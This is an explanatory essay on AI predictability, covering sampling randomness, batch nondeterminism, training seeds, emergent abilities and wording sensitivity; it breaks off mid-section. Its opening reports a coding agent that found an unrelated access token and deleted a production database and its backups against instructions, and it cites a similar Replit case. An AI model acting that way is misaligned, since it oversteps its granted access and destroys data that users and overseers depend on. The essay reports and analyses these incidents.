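# Are AI systems unpredictable to their developers?

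## What it means to predict an AI system

Journalists, executives, officials and lawyers often describe AI systems as unpredictable, and many say this is true even for the people who build them. They usually mean large language models, which are programs that continue a piece of text and that now answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands themselves. A developer may be unable to predict which words a chatbot will produce next, yet know fairly closely how often it will get a certain kind of question wrong. Another developer's system may give the same answer every time, and that answer may still surprise the developer. So whether AI systems are unpredictable to their developers depends on who is predicting, what they want to predict, when, and how precisely.

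An incident in April 2026 divided people on this point. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. He had a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) working on a routine task in a test copy of his system. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted his data. Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested.

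Ruwitch (2026) retold the story for NPR, the American public broadcaster, in *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning of how unpredictable the technology can be*. The NPR host introduced such models as "unpredictable, even for their creators", and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Ruwitch that the people who designed such a system "really have no idea what it wants". Crane drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that failings at Cursor and Railway had made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable". Experts in Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* (2026) looked at a string of mishaps that summer and emphasized human oversight and misunderstood instructions.

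These views conflict less than they seem to. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted the company, the Friday afternoon or the stray file involved, but it was much easier to predict that some agent would delete data against instructions. Crane himself lists earlier cases with the same tool, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database that its instructions had put off limits. "Inevitable" is still too strong a word for what happened at PocketOS, because a risk spread over many users need not affect any particular one.

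### From training to a deployed system

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows. Language models instead learn to do tasks from data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and these numbers determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the process that sets the weights.

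In pre-training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. An explainer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example "to be or not to …". If the model assigns a high probability to "the", its loss (the measure of error) is high, and the adjustment makes "be" more probable next time. After very many such steps, the model continues text well, but it is still poor at refusing harmful requests and thinking problems through.

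In post-training, people rate the model's answers, or developers supply worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the algorithm adjusts the weights again. The developers then freeze the model. In most products, the weights stay the same until the developers release a new version, however many customers use the model.

Customers use a model's weights only as part of a larger system. The company that deploys the model starts each conversation with a system prompt, an often hidden text that sets out how the model should behave. It may also add tools, such as web search or a calculator, and filters that block or rewrite answers. Software also picks each next token from the model's probabilities, usually partly at random, which is called sampling.

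Developers choose the data, the training goal and the code, but not the individual weights, of which a large model has many billions. They can inspect every weight and still not be able to tell how the model will answer, because the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They mostly have to run the model to find out.

### What an output depends on

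All of this fits into two lines:

output = f(weights, input, random draw, surroundings)

weights = g(data, code, seed)

The input is what the user typed, with the conversation so far. The random draw is the chance involved in sampling the output. "Surroundings" covers the rest of the deployed system, including the system prompt, tool outputs, filters, sampling settings, and how the chips divide up the arithmetic. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so that developers can in principle repeat the run. If every term in the formula is the same, the output is the same.

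When two outputs differ, we can test whether one term explains the difference by holding all the others fixed and checking whether the difference remains. CSET gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1. When it was released, many users noticed that it would not criticise China's ruling party, but those refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran them independently. Because the weights and questions were the same, CSET attributes the refusals to a filtering layer around the model.

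Chance can make a single comparison misleading. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly nine times in ten, and rewording the question makes no difference. Someone who tries each wording once will still get a right answer to the old wording and a wrong answer to the new one 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and may well blame the rewording. The remedy is to sample each condition many times.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, did this on a large scale. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in 10 ways (one version assigned the model a creative persona, another contained typing errors), and collected 100 answers for every pairing of model and wording. The choice of model accounted for about 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the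 wording for 36%, and repetition of the same request to the same model for 11%. The remaining 12% came from particular pairings, since some wordings helped some models much more than others. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for 51%, the wording for only 4%, and repetition for 34%. There seems to be no general answer to how random these systems are, even within one experiment. The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. Their "model" factor includes each provider's default settings, so it combines the effects of the model's weights and those settings.

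*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable models are on reasoning problems, found that pure repeat effects made up only 1.2% of the variance when comparing reasoning strategies and 0.6% when comparing models. These low figures are poor evidence that single answers are stable, because a repeat effect registers only when one whole rerun comes out better or worse than another. If one question flips from right to wrong between reruns while another flips from wrong to right, the change would be counted in the roughly one quarter of the variance that remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for task, question, system, repeat and output length.

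Some conditions are much easier to vary than others. Anyone can repeat or reword a question. But to find out whether a quirk came from the random seed or the training data, a developer would have to retrain the model with one of them changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers can seldom run this kind of test in full on the largest models.

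### Who predicts, what, when and how precisely

Prediction has to happen before a system produces an output, unlike finding the output's cause. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, is the fullest attempt to define it. The paper defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as whether an answer is correct or safe. What people try to predict is therefore seldom the exact text. For example, someone who asks a model for a marketing speech wants wording they could not have foreseen, but also wants to know beforehand that it will contain nothing offensive.

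Their illustration has six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who knows the road or the weather, respectively, can judge quite well when to stay at home. Two more fail on certain combinations of bends and fog, so the passenger needs to know both. The failures of the last two follow no pattern that a simple formula could capture, and perhaps no pattern at all. The passenger can't work out from the average success rate which journeys are likely to fail.

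From this the paper builds a measure. Take a family of possible predictors, F, and a budget, b, which limits their data, computing power and so on. The unpredictability Q of a system is the lowest average error that any predictor within those limits can reach:

Q = minimum, over predictors p̂ in F with budget b, of the average of S(p̂, v)

Here p̂ is the predicted probability of a good outcome for a given request, system and user, v is the actual outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and S is a penalty for the gap between p̂ and v. A common choice for S is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap. Because Q is a minimum over a set of predictors, it has no value until someone specifies that set. So a system is unpredictable only to someone with particular means of prediction.

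In the PocketOS case, what could be predicted depended on who was predicting. Anthropic's developers knew a lot about the model and nothing about Crane's files. Crane knew his files, but writes that he would never have stored the token had he known it could delete live data. Railway had designed the token's reach, yet by Crane's account its chief executive replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the predictor can also be the system itself, estimating its own chance of success, or a separate statistical model. The paper describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, tidied up messy data. A small predictor estimated GPT-3's chance of success on each item without seeing its answer. By rejecting items with an estimate below 1%, the researchers avoided 46% of the failures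 and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better guide, but it is only available after running GPT-3.

Users also try to predict AI systems, and they don't always do it well. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) measures how far a user *feels* able to predict a system, and one person interviewed for it expected this feeling to grow with experience. But the feeling can be mistaken. In later work that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also describes, Zhou and colleagues found that how hard a question seems to people is a good predictor of whether language models will fail on it, but that people make poor use of this when they try to spot the errors.

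Someone may want to predict a single answer, the rate at which a kind of behaviour will occur, an ability, or a kind of behaviour that nobody has yet seen. The definition handles the last of these least well, because calculating Q requires naming the outcome to score, and nobody has thought to name a new kind of behaviour. A developer can therefore have excellent forecasts of every named outcome and still be surprised by behaviour that nobody named.

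A developer may make forecasts about a model before it exists, based on the amount of data and computing power that will go into it. Before release, the developer can test the finished model, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in such tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Once the model is in use, prediction can wait until after the model has produced an output but before that output takes effect. A check between the PocketOS agent and Railway would only have had to recognise a command to delete a volume, which is far easier than foreseeing in January that an agent would issue one in April.

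Finally, predictions differ in how precise they are. A forecast that coding agents will sometimes delete things is almost certain to be right, but it is too vague to be much use. A company deciding whether to let an agent near its live data needs an estimated rate, such as one session in ten thousand, and it matters a good deal if the true rate is one in a thousand.

### Random, unexplained, unreliable, uncontrolled

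People often use "unpredictable" where they mean one of these other words.

Randomness limits predictions of single outcomes more than predictions of rates. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates that even the best possible forecaster, who always gives heads a probability of 0.7, has an average Brier score of 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21 on single tosses, and no amount of computing power will lower it. Over a thousand tosses, the same forecaster can predict between 670 and 730 heads and be right more than 95% of the time. Similarly, when a chatbot samples its answers, a forecaster may know how often it gives a particular answer without being able to predict whether it will do so next time.

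A deterministic system can also be hard to predict in practice. Q is zero for a fully deterministic system if the family of predictors contains every computable function. Real forecasters have no such family, and the paper acknowledges that finding the perfect predictor would be intractable in practice. So a model can have a stable, repeatable habit that its developers did not foresee. For example, according to CSET, two post-training processes together produced a preoccupation with goblins in OpenAI's GPT models.

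Explaining a failure after it happens is different from predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* imagines a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and asks whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can explain it now. CSET mentions a medical model that judged the risk of disease from chest X-rays but relied on the watermarks of particular hospitals. That reliance completely explains its errors, but the explanation didn't help anyone who trusted the model before somebody noticed. Zhou's small predictor, by contrast, anticipated many of GPT-3's failures without a theory of why they happened. Even a system that anyone can understand may fail in places that are hard to foresee. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" is easy to understand, but to know in advance where it will be wrong, one has to be able to recognise cats. Crane's agent produced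 what he calls a written confession, which listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of the cause, because it is one more output of the model, and language models can imitate a human explanation without giving the actual one.

Reliability is about how often a system fails. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), which drew up definitions from the concerns of an international panel of experts, ties predictability to the question "what will the system do?" and points out that failure can itself be predictable. Rabanser and colleagues use a consistency score that also treats failure this way, (2p − 1)², where p is an agent's success rate on a task it attempts repeatedly. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They use "predictability"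 more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. They also hold that foreseeable failures are better than a smaller number that come without warning. That seems right when a person can step in where failures are expected, and less obviously right when nobody can.

Control is the ability to stop or correct a system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes the view that effective human control requires predictability. That is true for a supervisor who has to decide when to intervene, but some forms of control work without prediction. If Railway's token had permitted only changes to domain names, the agent could not have used it to delete the volume, whether or not anyone had foreseen the attempt. Crane makes much the same point when he calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and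 asks for limits in the token system itself. Prediction also does not guarantee control. A company that publishes its model's weights can be fairly sure that somebody will remove the safeguards, but it cannot recall the copies.

### A wrong refund period

In a hypothetical case, an online shoe shop gives customers 30 days to claim a refund. Its support chatbot, which runs on a model from an outside developer, tells a customer that she has 14 days. The shop's engineer wants to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer and whether anyone should have predicted it.

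She starts with the simplest test, asking the same system the same question 200 times. If it answers 30 days 194 times and 14 days six times, the random draw decided which answer this customer got. Nobody could have predicted that this particular customer would get the wrong answer, but anyone who had run the test before launch could have predicted the error rate of about 3%. At a thousand such questions a day, that is about thirty misinformed customers.

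If all 200 answers give 14 days, luck is not the explanation, and she checks the wording of the question. Perhaps the chatbot gives the right period whenever a question contains the word "refund", but the customer asked how long she had to "send the shoes back". This dependence on wording is called input sensitivity. The shop could have found it by trying a few dozen phrasings, but it could not realistically have tried them all.

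Suppose the wording makes no difference. The engineer then checks the rest of the chatbot's setup and finds that its search tool has been fetching last year's policy page. When she removes the page, the answer becomes 30. The shop could have predicted this error without knowing anything about AI, but the model's developer, however skilled, could not have, because it had never seen the page.

It is also possible that the surroundings are in order and the weights have changed. Suppose the developer replaced the model overnight, and the previous version still answers 30 when given the same question. The developer knew that a change was coming but did not know this shop's policy, while the shop knew its policy but did not know about the change.

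The output may also not have changed at all. For example, the shop may have lengthened its refund period from 14 days to 30 last week without anyone updating the system prompt. Comparing old answers with new ones won't reveal the problem, because the system still answers as it did before, even though the correct answer has changed. This is known as concept drift.

The hardest possibility is that the error comes from training. Suppose post-training rewarded short, confident answers, and the model now gives the refund period most common in its training text whenever a policy document runs to several pages. The error would then recur on every run, under every wording and in both versions of the model, and would disappear only when the engineer happened to shorten the document. Neither the shop nor the developer would have a test for this, because neither had thought that document length could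 matter. Once the engineer had found the pattern, she could predict the wrong answer every time.

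## Randomness in answering and in training

Chance affects a language model at two stages, with quite different consequences for prediction. It influences which weights training produces and, once the model is in use, which answer a particular customer gets.

### How a model picks the next token

For each next token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities:

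probability of token i = exp(score of token i / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens)

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the first token has a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 73%, and the second has 27%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 gives 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. At temperature 2 they are 62% and 38%. The weights and the original scores are the same in all three cases.

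As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always picks the token with the highest score.

Small amounts of chance build up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, a 300-token answer will contain only the most likely tokens about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the answer may differ too. In a small single-author study, *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, a range of requests 20 or 30 times each. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly 99% of the answers were distinct. However, Nicholson counted any difference in wording as a new answer, so two distinct answers may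 well have contained the same advice.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Some variation remains at temperature zero, even though the software no longer draws anything at random. In the same study, 24% of gpt-4o-mini's answers at that setting were distinct. The first answer to each question always counts as distinct, so a perfectly repeatable model would have scored 3% to 5%. A score of 24% corresponds to about five to seven versions of each answer.

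The explanation starts with rounding. A model's scores come from very long sums, and computers keep only a limited number of digits of each intermediate result, so the total can depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a program added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

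It is less obvious why the order changes from one request to the next. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the graphics chips running these models are mostly not the cause. Engineers have often blamed the chips because their many cores work in parallel and finish in no fixed order. But when a language model answers a question, the standard software hardly ever uses operations whose result depends on which core finishes first, and a graphics chip that repeats the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

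The order of the additions changes because a server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches. When a batch is too small to keep every core busy, for instance, the fastest method is to split one long sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the customer can't see. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again and processed them in the same way, it would produce the same answers. In the earlier formula, this kind of nondeterminism comes from the surroundings.

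Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change the text. But when the top two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can change which one ranks first, and the answers differ from that point on.

To see how often this happens, the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model from China's Alibaba. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City", both of which are right. The company counted distinct texts without grading them, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the later differences mattered to a reader.

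The company then rewrote the three kinds of operation in which batch size affects the order of addition, so that each always adds in the same order. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, published later that month, describes the same fix in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang also lets a customer attach a seed to a request, so that the same input and seed produce the same text even at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and for reproducing results. A provider that pays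 for its chips by the hour has a reason to leave it off, because slower answers cost more to produce.

Providers can therefore remove nondeterminism at temperature zero if they accept the engineering work and cost. Removing it helps a developer replay an answer that went wrong and look for the cause. It doesn't help her predict how the model will answer a new question, so a deterministic model isn't necessarily predictable or controllable.

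### From single answers to rates

Developers can forecast an error rate more precisely if they repeat the question more times, just as an opinion poll is more precise when it surveys more people. The engineer at the online shoe shop got six wrong answers out of 200, or 3%, but with so few errors the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. If she asked 20,000 times and got 600 wrong answers, the range would narrow to roughly 2.8% to 3.2%. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so making the estimate ten times as precise requires a hundred times as many repeats.

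Detecting rare behaviour takes even more repeats. If each answer has a probability p of showing a behaviour, the chance of never seeing it in n answers is (1 − p) to the power of n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a developer who sees no cases in n answers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used this rule when they checked whether existing models reason in Greek about questions in Greek. None of 1,000 pieces of reasoning was in Greek, so the rate was probably at most 0.3%. That was precise enough for their purpose, but for a company that handles a million conversations a day, a bound of 0.3% on a harmful behaviour would still allow 3,000 cases daily. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 answers with no cases.

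Developers can realistically collect numbers like these for questions they have thought of. The result applies to those questions, with that wording and those settings.

A developer can even learn more from sampling than from running a model at temperature zero. Suppose a model gives two contradictory answers almost the same score. At temperature zero, she may see the same answer every time and conclude that the model's answer is settled. At temperature 1, she will see each answer about half the time and know that a small change elsewhere could change which one scores higher.

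### Chance in training

Before training starts, software fills the model's weights with random numbers and shuffles the training text. The seed fixes both.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures how much the starting weights and the data order each affect the final loss, using small models of 300 million weights, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Two independent influences of that size would have combined to about 0.0105. The figures are rough, with only five runs per condition, but they fit earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation, so a second one adds little.

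The losses were close together in all three conditions. Developers who only want to forecast the loss can mostly ignore the seed. But models with the same loss, or the same test score, can differ in other ways.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made this point by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the normal pictures gave almost no indication of its score on the pixelated ones. Other changes to the pictures exposed much less variation. When the researchers brightened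 them, for example, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Here the seed determined which of several equally good solutions a model adopted, because the data did not. This differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. If the training pictures had contained a misleading clue, one would expect every copy to rely on it and fail in the same way.

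Some of their other examples were closer to practical use. The researchers trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. The copies varied more in accuracy on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also trained BERT, an early language model, five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models agreed with human judgements about equally well (correlations between 0.87 and 0.90), but differed considerably in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women.

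Those models were small, and more recent work suggests that the differences between copies shrink as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that such copies assign to the next token. The copies became more alike early in training, then diverged, then slowly converged again. This second convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. Copies agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

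Disagreement between separately trained copies of a model shrinks slowly as the model gets larger. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports that it falls in proportion to the number of weights raised to a power between about −0.08 and −0.20. A model ten times as large therefore has 17% to 37% less disagreement between copies. If the trend held over a thousandfold increase in size, between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the disagreement would remain. The errors that all copies share fell faster, so in larger models a growing share of the avoidable error is specific to one training run. However, these are measurements of next-token probabilities, and a small difference in those can mean a large difference in behavior or none.

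Benchmark averages can also make copies look more alike than they are. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three copies of a model with 3 billion weights, each trained with a different seed. Their average scores on a set of tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on one grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. The researchers' new training method seemed to harm grammar with one seed and improve it with another.

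### Abilities that depend on the seed

Variation of a point or two would not worry many developers. It matters more whether a model has an ability at all, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers disagree about how real these jumps are. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines one part of this dispute, the effect of training a great many models of each size instead of one.

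In their main experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether they had learned a method that worked on longer sums. They trained models of each size with 200 different seeds. All of the smallest models failed. From a certain size onwards, the results fell into two clusters, where some models got most of the long sums right and the others got most of them wrong. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

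This affects how to read a graph of ability against size. Researchers usually train one model of each size. If the smaller model happens to come from the failing group and the next size up from the successful group, the graph shows a sudden leap, even though only the probability of success changed between the two sizes. The same experiment with a different seed can produce a smooth line. Models trained on a counting task, with 250 seeds for each size, also formed two clusters.

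Training large models this many times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from an existing language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. They made 80 versions of it by replacing the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained each version further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required form. At 10%, the scores again formed two clusters, one close to zero and one at 25% or above. When exam questions made up more than 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better. A model three times as large did so consistently with only 10% exam questions. In this experiment, the seed mostly determined whether a model learned to answer in the right format,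 which is a more modest ability than "emergence" may suggest.

Larger models did not always vary less. In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With 80 seeds for each size, models with three layers mostly scored about 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, because the larger models were all more systematic but the seed determined which rule they followed.

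Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed this up with Pythia, a family of language models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that it had already seen once. Some of the small models never learned to do this, but every model at the two largest sizes did. The models that learned it did so at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each case the ability appeared abruptly, when parts of the model began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version of the model from just before that point, that version gained most of the ability.

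Together, these experiments suggest that the seed matters most for abilities that a model of a given size can only just acquire. A frontier model will surely learn to write grammatical English whatever the seed, but its newest and most difficult abilities might depend on the seed, and those are the ones people most want to forecast. However, this is an extrapolation from models hundreds or thousands of times smaller, and the experiment with English questions shows that variation doesn't always shrink in an orderly way.

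### Seeds in post-training

Post-training with reinforcement learning also adds randomness, because the answers a model happens to sample influence its weights. The model produces several answers to a question, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that one common method, GRPO, learns from differences in reward among the answers just sampled, so it learns little when most of them agree.

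Kirouane and Petrocheilos discovered the effect of the seed by accident while teaching a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. For weeks they compared versions of their training data and used the differences in test scores to build better ones. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change of data or method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

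The weak second run was worse in some respects but not in others. It left out the answer line that the instructions asked for in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. But all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. So from one run, the developers could have forecast quite confidently that the next model would reason in Greek, but not whether it would include the answer line.

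Other work from 2026 shows less variation. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), which reports on reinforcement learning for mathematics, three GRPO runs with different seeds reached average scores of 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) fine-tuned a model five times and measured how often it preferred one programming style to another. The five rates were close together compared with the differences of 0.3 to 0.6 that the researchers report elsewhere. The researchers treat this result as a rough indication because they varied the sample of training data rather than the algorithm's seed, and did so in only one setting.

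The spread in post-training results depends on the method and, as the Greek models show, on which behaviour is measured, so it would be wrong to call post-training unpredictable in general.

Some of what looks like luck in post-training may come from the original training run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this in an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They trained 278 small models, identical except for the seed, on statements such as the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code, without coordinates, so the models had to infer its location from the statements. The final losses of all 278 were within 5% of each other. The researchers then trained every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The training examples for this task never mixed cities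 in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test examples did.

On angles like those in the training examples, the typical model was right 89% of the time. On the mixed ones, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Just two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest losses, so a low loss hardly helped to identify them. To separate the effects of the two stages, Yang and Park took seven of the models and taught each one the new task 14 times, with the examples in a different order each time. The order made little difference except in models near the boundary between good and bad.

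The researchers traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied the true coordinates directly, and accuracy on the mixed angles rose from 17% to 90%. This is strong evidence for the cause, but only in a six-layer model of a toy world. They have only partly confirmed it in ordinary language models, using Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights. When they transferred a strong copy's internal representations into a weak copy, the weak copy usually generalised better.

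### What a single training run leaves open

To measure the spread across seeds, a developer has to train the model several times, and even a few runs are expensive and give only a rough estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. They would have needed about 11 runs of each version to confirm the largest effect they measured, and about 40 to confirm a smaller one. They had the resources for neither, even though they were only fine-tuning an existing model on a single machine.

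Training a leading model costs so much that a second full run just to measure the effect of chance would be hard to justify, and developers cannot calculate the spread of results from one run. LMSYS and its partners made two reinforcement-learning runs match exactly by using special settings throughout the software, which helps with tracking down errors. But repeating a run with the same seed produces the same model, so the developer learns nothing about the models that other seeds would have produced. Developers can vary the seed in small models and extrapolate, but results may split into clusters of success and failure only above a certain model size.

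How much this ignorance matters depends on when someone makes the prediction. Before training, the developer can at best give a probability that the next model will have a certain borderline ability, and may not know what that probability is. After training, most of the problem disappears. Customers will use one particular set of weights, so it doesn't matter to them what the others would have been like. The developer can ask the finished model the same question thousands of times, test it on unusual inputs, and look inside it. In the experiment with the cities, a simple check of the internal map before any fine-tuning ranked seven of the 15 good models in its top tenth. The check was far from reliable, but it did much better than the loss.

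Repeating tests on a finished model can't reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. The 50 image classifiers seemed practically the same until they were tested on pixelated pictures. D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers test explicitly for every behaviour they require, since a good average score doesn't guarantee any of them.

A trained model can be tested, even though chance played a part in its training. A clinic that buys one of the ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease needs to know how that copy handles photographs from the clinic's own camera. It can learn a good deal by testing the copy on a few hundred of them, and the other nine copies are irrelevant. The developers would find it harder to guarantee the same accuracy for an eleventh copy that they had not yet trained.

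## Sensitivity to the wording of the input

A frozen model that runs at temperature zero on repeatable software gives the same answer whenever it receives the same text. It may still give a different answer when someone words the same question differently, as with the customer who wanted to "send the shoes back".

### Why equivalent questions can get different answers

Software splits a question into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model's layers multiply and add these numbers to produce a score for each possible next token. Two wordings of a question consist of different tokens, so the calculation starts from different numbers and almost always ends with different scores.

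Rewording a question usually leaves the same answer with the highest score. But suppose one wording gives the token "30" a score of 2.1 and "14" a score of 2.0, and another wording swaps the two scores. At temperature zero, the customer then gets the answer 14 days instead of 30, although no randomness is involved.

Ordinary training does not force a model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question, and no step of pre-training checks whether it does. Models learn to treat many wordings alike as a by-product of learning to predict text, because doing so improves their predictions. Even a colon can change a model's answer if colons happened to accompany certain answers in the training data.

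Post-training seems to make models less sensitive to rewording. In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) gave older models reworded requests and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning and style, with 0 for identical answers. The average distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5, which had been through post-training, and 0.64 for GPT-2 Large, which had not. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-2 is also a far weaker model and some of the distance came from sampling. Some of the differences may also be reasonable. For example, one pair of requests asks for an explanation of a scan, first for a junior physician and then for a medical trainee, and a good teacher might well answer them differently.

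Developers can also directly train a model to give the same answer when a question is reworded. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), for example, looks for rewordings that expose unstable factual answers, for developers to use in training.

### The gap between the best and worst wording

A simple measure of sensitivity comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They call it the spread:

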